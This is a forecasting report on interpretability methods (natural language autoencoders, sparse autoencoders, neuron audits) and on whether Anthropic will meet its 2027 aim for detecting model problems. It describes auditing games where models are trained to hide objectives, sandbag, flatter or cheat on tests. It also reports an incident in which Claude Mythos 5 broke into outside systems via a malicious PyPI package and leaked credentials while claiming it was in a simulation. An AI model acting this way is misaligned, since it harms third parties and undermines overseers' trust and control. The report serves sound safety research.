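Two of the researchers tuned the grading instructions until they matched their own marks on 22 reports, then froze them for all runs. They had also added a clause giving more credit for evidence from a model's internals, because they thought the older instructions undervalued it. The clause could raise the scores of NLAs relative to a search of the training data, but it applies equally to SAEs, so it doesn't explain why NLAs did better than SAEs.

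### Fluent explanations that may be invented

Even when an SAE latent has a bad label, the latent is still a fixed direction that anyone can measure. An NLA's text comes from a language model and can include made-up details that read as fluently as accurate ones. For instance, on a couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, Anthropic's NLA produced the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt.

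Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a model extract checkable claims from the NLA's explanations and compare them with the original text. General claims about the subject were true more often than specific ones. Given a passage on Korean history, for example, the NLA might correctly identify the dynasty but name a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims.

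These checks cover only what an explanation states about the text. The claims that matter most for safety are about the model's reasoning, and no answer key exists for those. For some of them the team found independent support:

- An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the first Russian word appeared, which led the team to suspect faulty training data. It later found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original language.
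- Claude reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, when a rigged tool returned 492. The NLA's text suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand, and a separate method that traces the influence of SAE features agreed.
- The team edited an explanation so that a planned rhyme changed from "rabbit" to "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered Claude with the difference. This worked about half the time.

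The Russian case is the most convincing because the explanation led to a specific prediction about something outside the model, and the prediction came true. But all three cases are selected successes, and a forecaster would want to know how many hypotheses the team investigated without finding anything.

Later results differ on whether the problem gets worse during training. In Anthropic's NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that with the standard training recipe, explanations contained more unsupported details over time, even as they became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen used different models and measures, which may explain the difference. Chen also proposes a new training signal that limits this increase while keeping the gain in usefulness.

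*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a more basic objection. The reconstructor needs only enough information to pick out the right activation, so a text could identify an activation without explaining what the model does with it, just as a street address picks out a house without describing the people inside.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports how much reconstruction is possible without an explanation. Using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the researchers trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text. It explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read several activations, so copying the recent text would earn most of the score. That NLA did copy a good deal, quoting 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text on average, compared with 2.8 for one that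 read a single activation. The researchers saw no major harm in their other tests, but a reconstruction score can rise because an NLA quotes the text better, even if its explanations haven't improved.

### What happened when the baseline was a transcript

The toughest published comparison is in *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), by Adam Karvonen, Euan Ong, Subhash Kantamneni and Samuel Marks. All but Karvonen had also worked on the NLA paper. In the test, a language model predicts whether changing some feature of a prompt would change another model's behaviour. One version of the predictor gets only the transcript, while others also get the output of an interpretability tool.

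The researchers tested three tools, including NLAs, and none improved the predictions for either target model. They revised the prompts by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but neither improved the predictions. The same kinds of tool had clearly helped in auditing games, where someone had trained a narrow flaw into the model.

The NLA's output usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour but rarely connected them. It explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of the claims where an edit changed the behaviour. The predictor had to guess from which concepts appeared near the relevant words, and it could often have made the same guess from the transcript.

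Bazzani and Mossing found a task where the NLA did add something. They prompted Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay writer. For nearly all 32 wordings of the question, Qwen's guesses were more accurate when it was given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it was given the text itself. The activations evidently held information that was missing from the model's direct answers.

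But Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, guessed far better than either version of Qwen just by reading the text. For someone auditing a small model, the simplest strong baseline is to ask a bigger one. Auditors can't do this when the model under audit is the most capable one available, so the comparison doesn't settle the case in which an NLA would be most valuable.

In the same study, all the evaluations improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and Qwen's methods for solving maths problems. When a judge penalised false claims throughout training, the NLA made fewer of them, largely by becoming vague. A short phase of such training at the end worked better, increasing accuracy without much loss elsewhere.

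### Two forecasts about NLAs

Each of the following claims can come true only through a study published after 5 December 2026. If nobody publishes a suitable study in time, the claim counts as false.

| Part | Finding planted flaws | Predicting the effect of an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Agents with an NLA identify the planted flaw more often than agents without one | Predictions made with NLA text are more accurate than predictions made without it |
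| Cases | At least five model organisms with different flaws, excluding the one in Anthropic's game, and no access to training data | The edits from *Would this change your answer?*, or new ones made by the same procedure, for at least two models |
| Comparator | The same agent with every other tool and an equal budget | The same predictor with the transcript only, tuned equally hard |
| Threshold | At least 10 percentage points more wins across all the organisms | A gain larger than its 95% margin of error on each model |
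| Judge | Someone with no stake in NLAs, working from public results | The same |
| Date | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2027 |
| Probability | 30% | 15% |

The 30% is the product of two guesses. There is perhaps a 50% chance that someone runs such a broad comparison within 13 months. If someone does, NLAs have perhaps a 60% chance of meeting the threshold, given Anthropic's result and the clear gains in other auditing games. The threshold is demanding, since even Anthropic's result would only just meet it.

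For the other claim, a forecaster might have started at 25%, a little above the record of earlier interpretability methods, because AI agents can now try many more versions of a tool. The August failure lowers that estimate. The first serious attempt might have failed half the time even if some NLA will pass by the end of 2027, and about 95% of the time if none will. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.95, or 0.53, which reduces the odds from 0.33 to 0.18 and the probability to 15%. The probability could stay low if, as Bazzani and Mossing suggest, activations hold little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

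Research practice has improved since the SAE period. In the paper that introduced NLAs, Anthropic tested them on a task with a definite answer and compared them with SAEs and other methods. It also released its code, along with trained NLAs for open models. Some of the same people published a negative comparison three months later. For SAEs, the main negative results came 17 months after the first widely noticed result.

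The training objective still has the weakness that reconstruction is only a proxy for usefulness. Language models now write the explanations, grade them and often act as the auditors, so a flaw they share could affect every stage. The compute required has also increased. Reading every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require about 5 million tokens of output, whereas an SAE or a probe needs only a few matrix multiplications per token. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the compute by averaging activations over a stretch of text, which helped reveal invented facts spread over several tokens but hid a secret word that showed up mainly at one token.

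### The claim that networks are "already clean"

Cammarata helped establish superposition, the premise of the SAE programme, as the usual explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which the blog thezvi quotes at length, he argues that he and others misread the evidence about neurons.

His main example is the neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Looking again at pictures he had seen hundreds of times, he noticed that both have a V shape. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces and the corners of pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

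Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalisation. As a network trains, a neuron that responds to one thing starts responding to related things. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the beginning and end of this chain might conclude that the network had combined two unrelated concepts. If recursive generalisation is the explanation, there should be a trail of connections between the concepts, whereas superposition predicts unrelated concepts that rarely occur together.

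Anyone can check the best of his examples. A neuron in a large language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on some base64-encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses, they contained words with "pr". A false explanation would probably have failed that test. The V shape is weaker evidence, because a person who looks at varied pictures for long enough can usually find something they share.

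This flexibility matters when an AI system writes the explanations. In a sympathetic account on his blog Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball of OpenAI makes up a neuron that fires for sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, and reveals that Italy produces them all. He meant to show that a hidden connection can exist, but a capable model could probably invent a connection for many random lists. As a control, researchers could mix passages that activate several different neurons, present them as if they belonged to one, and count how often the explainer still finds a single function. If it does so for 60% of these false neurons, then a rate of 90% for real ones is much weaker evidence than it appears.

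### From 1.7% to 90%

The most widely repeated number comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open language model. Each neuron can respond in a positive or a negative direction, and each direction is called a pole. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the model's neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters and has promised a technical companion paper.

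Readers compare this figure with the 1.7% of neurons that his 2023 project at OpenAI interpreted. thezvi cautions that the two figures aren't directly comparable, and they differ in almost every respect.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neurons | Neuron poles |
| Criterion | A short explanation captures over half the variance in the neuron's activations | The pole has one main job, possibly with offshoots |
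| Tools | Language models of 2023 | Language models of 2026 |
| Result | 1.7% | About 90% |

Counting poles instead of neurons makes the new figure higher. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, then each pole has one job in only 81% of neurons (0.9²). Even in those neurons, the two poles may have different jobs.

The change in criterion probably matters more. In 2023, a neuron passed only if a short explanation predicted how strongly it responded, including its many weak responses. A neuron whose main function accounts for 45% of the variance, with the rest spread across minor uses, would fail the 2023 test but could easily pass the new one.

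Two other figures help to separate these effects. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL and now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The model is the same as in 2023, so only the criterion, the tools and the judge have changed. The sampling error for 500 neurons is about four percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the difference. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, which predates the 2023 project, describes a study in which a person could quickly form a clear hypothesis about 35% of the neurons in an ordinary language model and about 60% in a model with a modified design.

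That study used different models, so its 35% isn't directly comparable with the other figures. Still, it suggests that people using a looser criterion already found about a third of neurons readable at a time when the strict criterion gave less than 2%. If so, the real advance since then is closer to a doubling than a fiftyfold increase, and some of the doubling may come from explainers that are better at finding connections.

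### Enthusiasts and sceptics

Ball said publication day might be "one of the most important single days in deep learning history". He was more careful on his blog, writing that Cammarata might be wrong, or might be right about neurons and wrong about what follows. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought people might remember it as a major moment in science.

According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its example neurons still seemed to have more than one meaning. Evžen Wybitul said online that the excitement came largely from OpenAI staff outside interpretability, and that interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, thought the work was fine.

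Reactions like these are weak evidence. The enthusiasts would probably have responded the same way to a convincing essay whose claims later failed, and specialists who have built careers on superposition may be slow to give it up. Nanda's argument about completeness deserves more weight than these reactions. He points out that a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a harmful plan when it fires together with one for socks, so knowing each neuron's main function doesn't reveal what combinations of neurons do.

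Even without surprising combinations, small gaps in understanding add up. If 97% of poles are understood and a behaviour depends on 50 of them, chosen independently, the chance of understanding all 50 is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. Cammarata expects the gaps to shrink because each explained neuron constrains the possible explanations of its neighbours, as in a crossword. He also thinks mapping a whole network may be easier than searching it for a vague concept such as deception. He suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but labels the idea highly speculative.

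Of the four claims that a demonstration can seem to support, Cammarata's random samples address the claim that readable neurons are typical, and they do so better than hand-picked examples would. The essay compares his view mainly with an older theory about neurons. Showing that readable neurons are useful would require comparing them with a probe, a prompt or an SAE on a practical task.

### Two forecasts about neurons

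One forecast applies a strict version of the old criterion to new models, and the other requires practical use. As before, a study must appear after 5 December 2026, and if none does, that counts as a no.

| Part | Predicting activations | Finding planted flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Short descriptions of neurons predict how strongly they respond | Agents with neuron descriptions identify the planted flaw more often than agents without them |
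| Cases | At least 200 neurons or poles, chosen at random from a language model with at least 30 billion parameters | At least five model organisms with different flaws, and no access to training data |
| Comparator | None, but the study must also report the score for shuffled descriptions | The same agent with the best other tools, including NLAs, and an equal budget |
| Threshold | Descriptions of 50 words or fewer explain over half the variance on unseen passages for at least half the sample | At least 10 percentage points more wins across all the organisms |
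| Judge | Someone with no stake in the claim, working from public results | The same |
| Date | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2027 |
| Probability | 15% | 9% |

The companion paper or a critic's reply could easily include the test of predicted activations, so the chance that someone runs it might be 60%. Passing looks much harder, because 98% of neurons failed the criterion in 2023, and weak, scattered responses are difficult to predict from a short description even when the main job is obvious. If the chance of passing is 25%, the chance that the test is both run and passed is 0.6 × 0.25, or 15%. If the test is run and only 20% of the sample passes, Cammarata could still be right that most neurons have one main job, but nobody could fairly say that a short description captures what those neurons do.

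For planted flaws, the estimate is about 9%, from a 35% chance that someone runs the comparison and a 25% chance that neurons perform best if they do. The audit of Qwen3-32B hardly changes this estimate, since neurons could have clear functions and still be less convenient for an auditor than a paragraph of NLA text. One successful audit that started from neuron descriptions, even on a single model organism, would change it much more, because it would show that an agent can find the relevant fact among millions of small ones.

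Cammarata's audit improves on early SAE research by reporting how many units remain unexplained, and he calls both the audit and his wider argument provisional. He also reversed a position that had helped build his reputation. But "clean" is as vague as "interpreting" was in 2023, because a network whose neurons all have clear functions may still reach its answers in ways that nobody understands. Goodfire could settle much of this by publishing the descriptions in its companion paper before anyone tests them, so that others can try to predict the activations from them.

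## Estimating whether Anthropic will meet its 2027 aim

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had a goal of getting to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The goal has a date but lacks most of the other details needed to score it. Depending on how someone fills them in, the probability of meeting it could be anywhere from about 2% to 95%.

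### A company goal and a personal bet

Amodei also wrote in the essay that he "would bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, which puts the deadline between April 2030 and April 2035. That is his own prediction, separate from Anthropic's 2027 aim, for which he gave no odds.

If Anthropic misses the goal, Amodei could still win the bet. The bet also lends the goal less support than one might think. Suppose "bet strongly" means 85% by April 2035, and that success, if it hasn't come yet, is equally likely to come in each year. The end of 2027 is 2.7 years into the ten, so the chance of success by then is

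$$1 - 0.15^{0.27} \approx 40\%$$

This is probably too high, because someone who expected the same odds every year from the first would be unlikely to name a window that starts in 2030. A reader who fully trusts Amodei's bet should therefore put the goal below 40%, unless they think the goal is easier to achieve than what the bet describes. That reading is possible because the phrase "very advanced AI" appears in the bet but not in the goal.

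Amodei had reason to want the earlier date, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If they did, a diagnostic tool that matured in 2032 would be too late for them.

### What the sentence leaves open

"Reliably" could mean that repeated checks give the same result, that a tool rarely misses a flaw, or that it rarely raises a false alarm. False alarms matter most when flaws are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have a hidden motive, and a tool flags 90% of those and 10% of the others. It flags 45 models with a hidden motive and 95 without one, so only 32% of the flagged models have one.

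Checking whether a tool finds "most" problems requires a list of problems, and a tool could find most kinds while missing the most dangerous one. Amodei's long-run hope is for a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses to jailbreaks, and a model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. That list is much broader than deception, and it includes cognitive strengths, which aren't problems.

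Anthropic has since defined one kind of problem, misalignment, more carefully, but the definition makes cases harder to count. Its August 2026 risk report, which thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, defines misalignment as a property of a computation inside the model. A computation qualifies if it could affect the output and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it clearly objectionable, but it "need not be observable". Because the total includes unobservable cases, nobody could know that they had found most of them. A test has to count something else, such as flaws that researchers planted or that later came to light.

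Amodei also didn't say whether interpretability has to work without other methods. He compared it to an MRI scan that doctors use alongside drugs, which suggests it would be combined with them. But if investigators both talk to a model and examine its activations, someone has to decide which method to credit for what they find.

Finally, "by 2027" normally means before 2027 begins, which was less than four weeks away on 5 December 2026. But many people use the phrase to mean by the end of the year. The later deadline gives Anthropic another year to meet its aim and leaves enough uncertainty to make a forecast useful.

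### Three versions of the aim

Each version below fills in the missing parts differently. As with the forecasts about NLAs, a result that nobody publishes counts as a no.

| Part | Lenient | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Interpretability contributes evidence to most pre-release assessments | Interpretability finds most planted flaws in blind tests | Interpretability finds most of the serious flaws that behavioural tests miss |
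| Cases | Models that Anthropic releases in 2027 with a system card | At least ten models with different planted flaws, made by at least two training methods, mixed with at least ten sound models | Serious flaws in models that Anthropic releases in 2027, at least five in all, that someone later confirms |
| Comparator | None | The same investigators without interpretability tools | Anthropic's behavioural tests before release |
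| Threshold | More than half of the system cards report an interpretability finding about the model's alignment | One answer per model, right for more than half of the flawed models and at least 10 percentage points above the comparator, with false alarms on at most 10% of the sound models | Interpretability identified more than half of these flaws before release |
| Judge | Anyone who reads the system cards | Someone with no stake in the tools | Outside reviewers who can see the pre-release findings |
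| Date | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2027 |

The strict version is meant to cover flaws that show up once people are using a model, but counting only those would leave out the flaws that interpretability revealed and Anthropic fixed before release. If behavioural tests miss ten flaws, and interpretability reveals six of them before release while the other four appear in use, that count gives interpretability zero out of four. Counting every confirmed flaw that behavioural tests missed gives it six out of ten.

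The minimum of five flaws is a compromise. A tool with a 40% chance of finding each flaw independently would still have a 32% chance of finding at least three of the five. A larger minimum would reduce the role of luck, but Anthropic might not have enough serious flaws in a year to reach it.

### What the 2026 assessments contain

Anthropic's current practice nearly settles whether it will meet the lenient version of its aim. When it retired its roadmap goal on interpretability in October, Anthropic said all recent system cards included interpretability evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

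A contribution can be small, though. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, argued that earlier models had probably not been hiding dangerous goals. Its main reason was that such goals would have produced warning signs in use. Anthropic was also "further reassured by the limited amount of white-box interpretability-based investigation" it had done. ("White-box" tools examine a model's internals.) Evidence like this would satisfy the lenient version even if removing it would leave every conclusion unchanged.

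The version also does not cover unreleased models. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the retired goal let a senior official approve temporary internal use of a new model before its audit was complete, and Anthropic expected this to happen usually. The August risk report also describes a model, intended only for internal use, that is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

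The claim would be much less certain if it covered other companies. *How we measure alignment* describes the three approaches OpenAI currently invests in, which don't include interpretability: fixed tests for known risks, observation of models in training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. Interpretability may still enter OpenAI's assessments through outside researchers. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Goodfire, which will send interpretability researchers to examine the models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

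### From one auditing game to 56 models

Anthropic ran its best-known test with planted flaws in March 2025. It trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and to hide this, the same kind of motive that NLA auditors later had to find. Four teams of people investigated the model, and three identified the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In April 2025, Amodei wrote that some of the successful teams had used interpretability tools productively.

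Three of the four teams succeeded, but all four were looking for the same flaw, so the result doesn't show what share of flaws auditors can find. It also can't give a false-alarm rate, because the teams were asked to work out what was wrong with the model and so knew that something was. Nor does it show that the successful teams needed interpretability. Marks later counted searching the training data by meaning as a good alternative to SAEs, but only people who have the training data can do this. Whether an auditor needs interpretability therefore depends on what else they can use.

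A later exercise suggests that SAEs help more when auditors can't access the data. Researchers rebuilt the flawed model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, so that others could study it. *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism* reports that simple black-box methods failed to uncover the model's objective, while an SAE feature revealed it. But the rebuilt model has the same flaw as the original, and a method that uncovers one hidden objective may not uncover another.

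Sheshadri and colleagues built their benchmark, AuditBench, to get past that limit. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on impossible programming tasks. They trained each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or invented documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models in all.

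The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In each condition, it could chat with the target and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. The team ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus an auxiliary model that writes varied passages for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
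| Chat, plus an auxiliary model that gets the target to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus an auxiliary model that writes the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by three to four points on models with the stronger training against confession. SAEs provided little benefit in any group.

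SAEs did help a lot with one model, which was biased against AI regulation. The agent succeeded in eight of 16 runs with them, up from one. An SAE surfaced latents related to regulation and government, and the agent then questioned the model about AI policy until the bias showed. But two of the black-box tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model. In another case, an SAE pointed to competitive programming, which was closely related to the hidden cheating, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between tool and agent, meaning that a tool can surface the right evidence but the investigator may not use it.

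These results are weaker evidence for the middle version than they look. An agent allowed ten guesses will score higher than one allowed only one. If the first guess was right in half of the successful runs, counting only first guesses would lower the best black-box score from 58% to 29%. All 56 models also had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would report a problem in a model that has none.

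### False alarms and flaws that are too easy

Wrongly accusing a sound model is a real danger. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models toward honesty, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted time on these false admissions.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare this kind of error with a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. Méloux and colleagues argue that many interpretability methods have a similar weakness, because they produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives.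 In an auditing game, including sound models tests one such alternative, that the tool finds something in every model.

The planted flaws may also be unrealistically easy to find. Researchers usually plant one by training a model briefly on a narrow set of examples, which changes a small, fairly readable part of the model's internals. A flaw that developed gradually over a whole training run might be more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* cautions that gains on planted behaviours may not carry over to ones that arise naturally.

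*How to train your model organism* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that white-box tools will help reliably. In its experiments, an agent tried to recover biases planted in models for clinical use. All three white-box tools helped with racial bias, but steering reduced the recovery score for age bias by 0.21. For gender bias, one tool tended to reveal less when the model had kept more of its original chat quality (a correlation of −0.40). If models with better chat quality are more realistic, that tool worked less well on the models that matter most. But among the models with racial bias, those that did better on their own clinical tasks revealed more.

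A test on ten models with different flaws could therefore give very different results depending on who trains the models. For this reason, the middle version requires two training methods, though a developer could still pick two that suit its tools.

### What pre-release auditing missed

The most important evidence for the strict version comes from four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In its assessment of the incidents, updated on 10 September 2026, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

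All four happened during cybersecurity tests from the same outside partner. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.

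Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this as an honest mistake, then changed its mind. When it showed each piece of evidence to separate copies of the model, they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning in only about 1% of cases. Anthropic now thinks the model tends to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and that it is reckless in pursuing a task. Anthropic had described milder forms of both tendencies in earlier system cards, so its tests had detected them but not how severe they could become.

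Anthropic used interpretability tools only when it investigated afterwards. Mythos 5 referred to a simulation in 234 of its actions, and in 44 of these (19%) NLA explanations suggested that the environment was real. A second tool measured how closely the activations resembled those that normally precede a given word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation and at 8.2% in comparable sentences. Anthropic called these results inconclusive on their own and only "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state.

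Some NLA explanations described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but Anthropic pointed out that they may only have summarised the text, because in those passages the model was writing out an argument that its surroundings were simulated. A separate check on another model was more encouraging. The signal for rationalising appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would stop if its targets were real but carried on anyway, and there was no reliable sign of it in answers where the model did stop.

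The behavioural experiments gave clearer results. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's limits just before a harmful step, but only 40% of the time when the same reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic said it trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions more than interpretability, partly because researchers have more experience with them.

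Interpretability does not deserve all the blame for the missed warning, because Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. NLAs and probes read activations, which a model produces only in response to an input, so they may find no sign of a flaw if nobody creates the situation that triggers it. A method that could find a tendency in the model's weights without triggering it first would be much closer to Amodei's brain scan, but none of the tools in these studies does that.

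A serious flaw can also go unnoticed for months. One of the incidents occurred in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model whose audit included NLAs. That version may have differed from the one Anthropic audited most closely, so the incident isn't clear evidence that the audit failed. thezvi made the broader criticism that Anthropic's safety case relies on noticing when models misbehave, yet Anthropic found the first incidents only through a large review prompted by events at OpenAI.

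If interpretability is going to find most hidden flaws in 2027, the probability that it would still have missed this one in 2026 is perhaps 0.57. If it isn't, the probability of a miss is 0.95. The miss should therefore multiply the odds in the strict forecast by a likelihood ratio of 0.6. The weak results of the later investigation partly repeat this evidence, so they don't get a separate ratio.

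### The December change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction over the past year. For most of its history, the team had tried to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into readable components. It had since moved toward work that should help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of detail.

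Lindsey mostly gives reasons why interpretability is needed. Anthropic wants it to explain misaligned behaviour, to catch that behaviour during training and use, and to predict how training will shape later models. Black-box monitoring may also be getting less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Incidents like the one on PyPI have also created demand for investigations, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

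The change should improve the odds of the middle version a little. More people will be working on tools for present-day problems, and the 6-to-18-month window runs from June 2027 to June 2028, so the end of 2027 falls a little past its midpoint. But the team's two applied priorities are monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. Someone tracing a cause already knows about the behaviour, so they have an easier starting point than someone doing a blind test.

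A greater need for a tool is also not evidence that it works. Google DeepMind made a similar change a year earlier, after disappointing results with SAEs, so a move toward practical work could follow either success or failure of the original plan. A ratio of 1.2 for the middle version seems about right.

### Nanda's doubts about reliability

Soon after Amodei's essay appeared, Neel Nanda argued, in a personal capacity, that interpretability probably won't provide a highly reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. He had once believed it would. The usual argument for interpretability is that a deceptive model can produce the answers people want, but faking its internal computations would be much harder. Nanda agreed that this is a weakness of behavioural tests but thought people weren't holding interpretability to the same standard. Interpretability tools also make errors, and superposition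 makes it difficult to interpret a model confidently even when the model isn't deceptive.

He also thought people underrated black-box methods. Investigators can read a model's reasoning, or edit it so that the model appears to have concluded that nobody is testing it. They can question many copies of the model and look for contradictions, or give it a tempting opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5 relied heavily on such methods.

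Nanda's standard was much higher than Amodei's. He used "highly reliable" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and a tool could detect most problems and still fall far short of that. His argument therefore counts heavily against relying on interpretability as the only safeguard, moderately against the strict version, and hardly at all against the lenient one. He was also unsure how to predict progress once many AI systems are doing the research.

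He expected interpretability to be useful as one safeguard among several, especially if its errors differ from those of the others. Suppose behavioural tests miss 30% of serious flaws, and interpretability catches 40% of those misses. Using both would cut the share of missed flaws from 30% to 18%. This would be a major gain in safety, but it would not meet the strict version, which requires interpretability to catch more than half of what the other tests miss.

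### The case for optimism

Amodei's confidence in 2025 came mainly from new work on circuits, groups of features that show the steps between a question and an answer. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activated a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. A year earlier, he wrote, researchers couldn't trace a model's reasoning like this or identify millions of concepts inside it. He acknowledged the 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet were probably a small fraction of the total, since even a small model might have a billion. But he didn't think interpretability had to be complete to be useful, because each advance makes it easier to look inside a model and diagnose its problems.

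Events since then support part of this. A year after the essay, audits using NLAs succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for other tools. The agent in AuditBench ran on a small model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that how a tool was set up for the agent mattered as much as the tool itself, but they suggest this may change as agents become more capable. AI agents can also try far more tool designs than a small team of people could in 2025.

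The strongest reason for optimism about the strict version is that the behavioural methods used for comparison may get weaker. They provide less evidence about a model that recognises tests and solves problems without writing down its reasoning. Even thezvi, who criticised much of Anthropic's risk report, thought that NLA evidence gave some reassurance that models weren't behaving well only because they had recognised a test. In another auditing game, which Sheshadri and colleagues cite, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose. When black-box methods fail, they leave more for interpretability to find, but their failure doesn't show that interpretability would find it.

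### Probabilities for the three versions

The ranges below are this report's own estimates, made by adjusting the base rates for earlier research. Another forecaster could reasonably choose different adjustments.

The lenient version depends on what a company does, so the best reference class is dated goals at AI companies. By the companies' own accounts, that class gives 60%, or odds of 1.5. If Anthropic is going to include interpretability evidence in most system cards in 2027, it would very probably be doing so already, with probability 0.95. If it isn't, the chance that all recent cards would have included such evidence is perhaps 0.08. The ratio is about 12, so

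$$1.5 \times 12 = 18, \qquad \frac{18}{19} \approx 95\%$$

A ratio of 6 would give 90% and a ratio of 20 would give 97%.

For the middle version, the record of earlier interpretability methods suggests 20% for one method, and doubling this to 40% allows for the number of methods that researchers may try by the end of 2027. The starting odds are 0.67. If some tool is going to pass, the tools of early 2026 could still have been as weak as they were in AuditBench and the NLA audits, with probability 0.45. If none will, weak results were more likely, at 0.9. That halves the odds, and the change of priorities multiplies them by 1.2:

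$$0.67 \times 0.5 \times 1.2 = 0.4, \qquad \frac{0.4}{1.4} \approx 29\%$$

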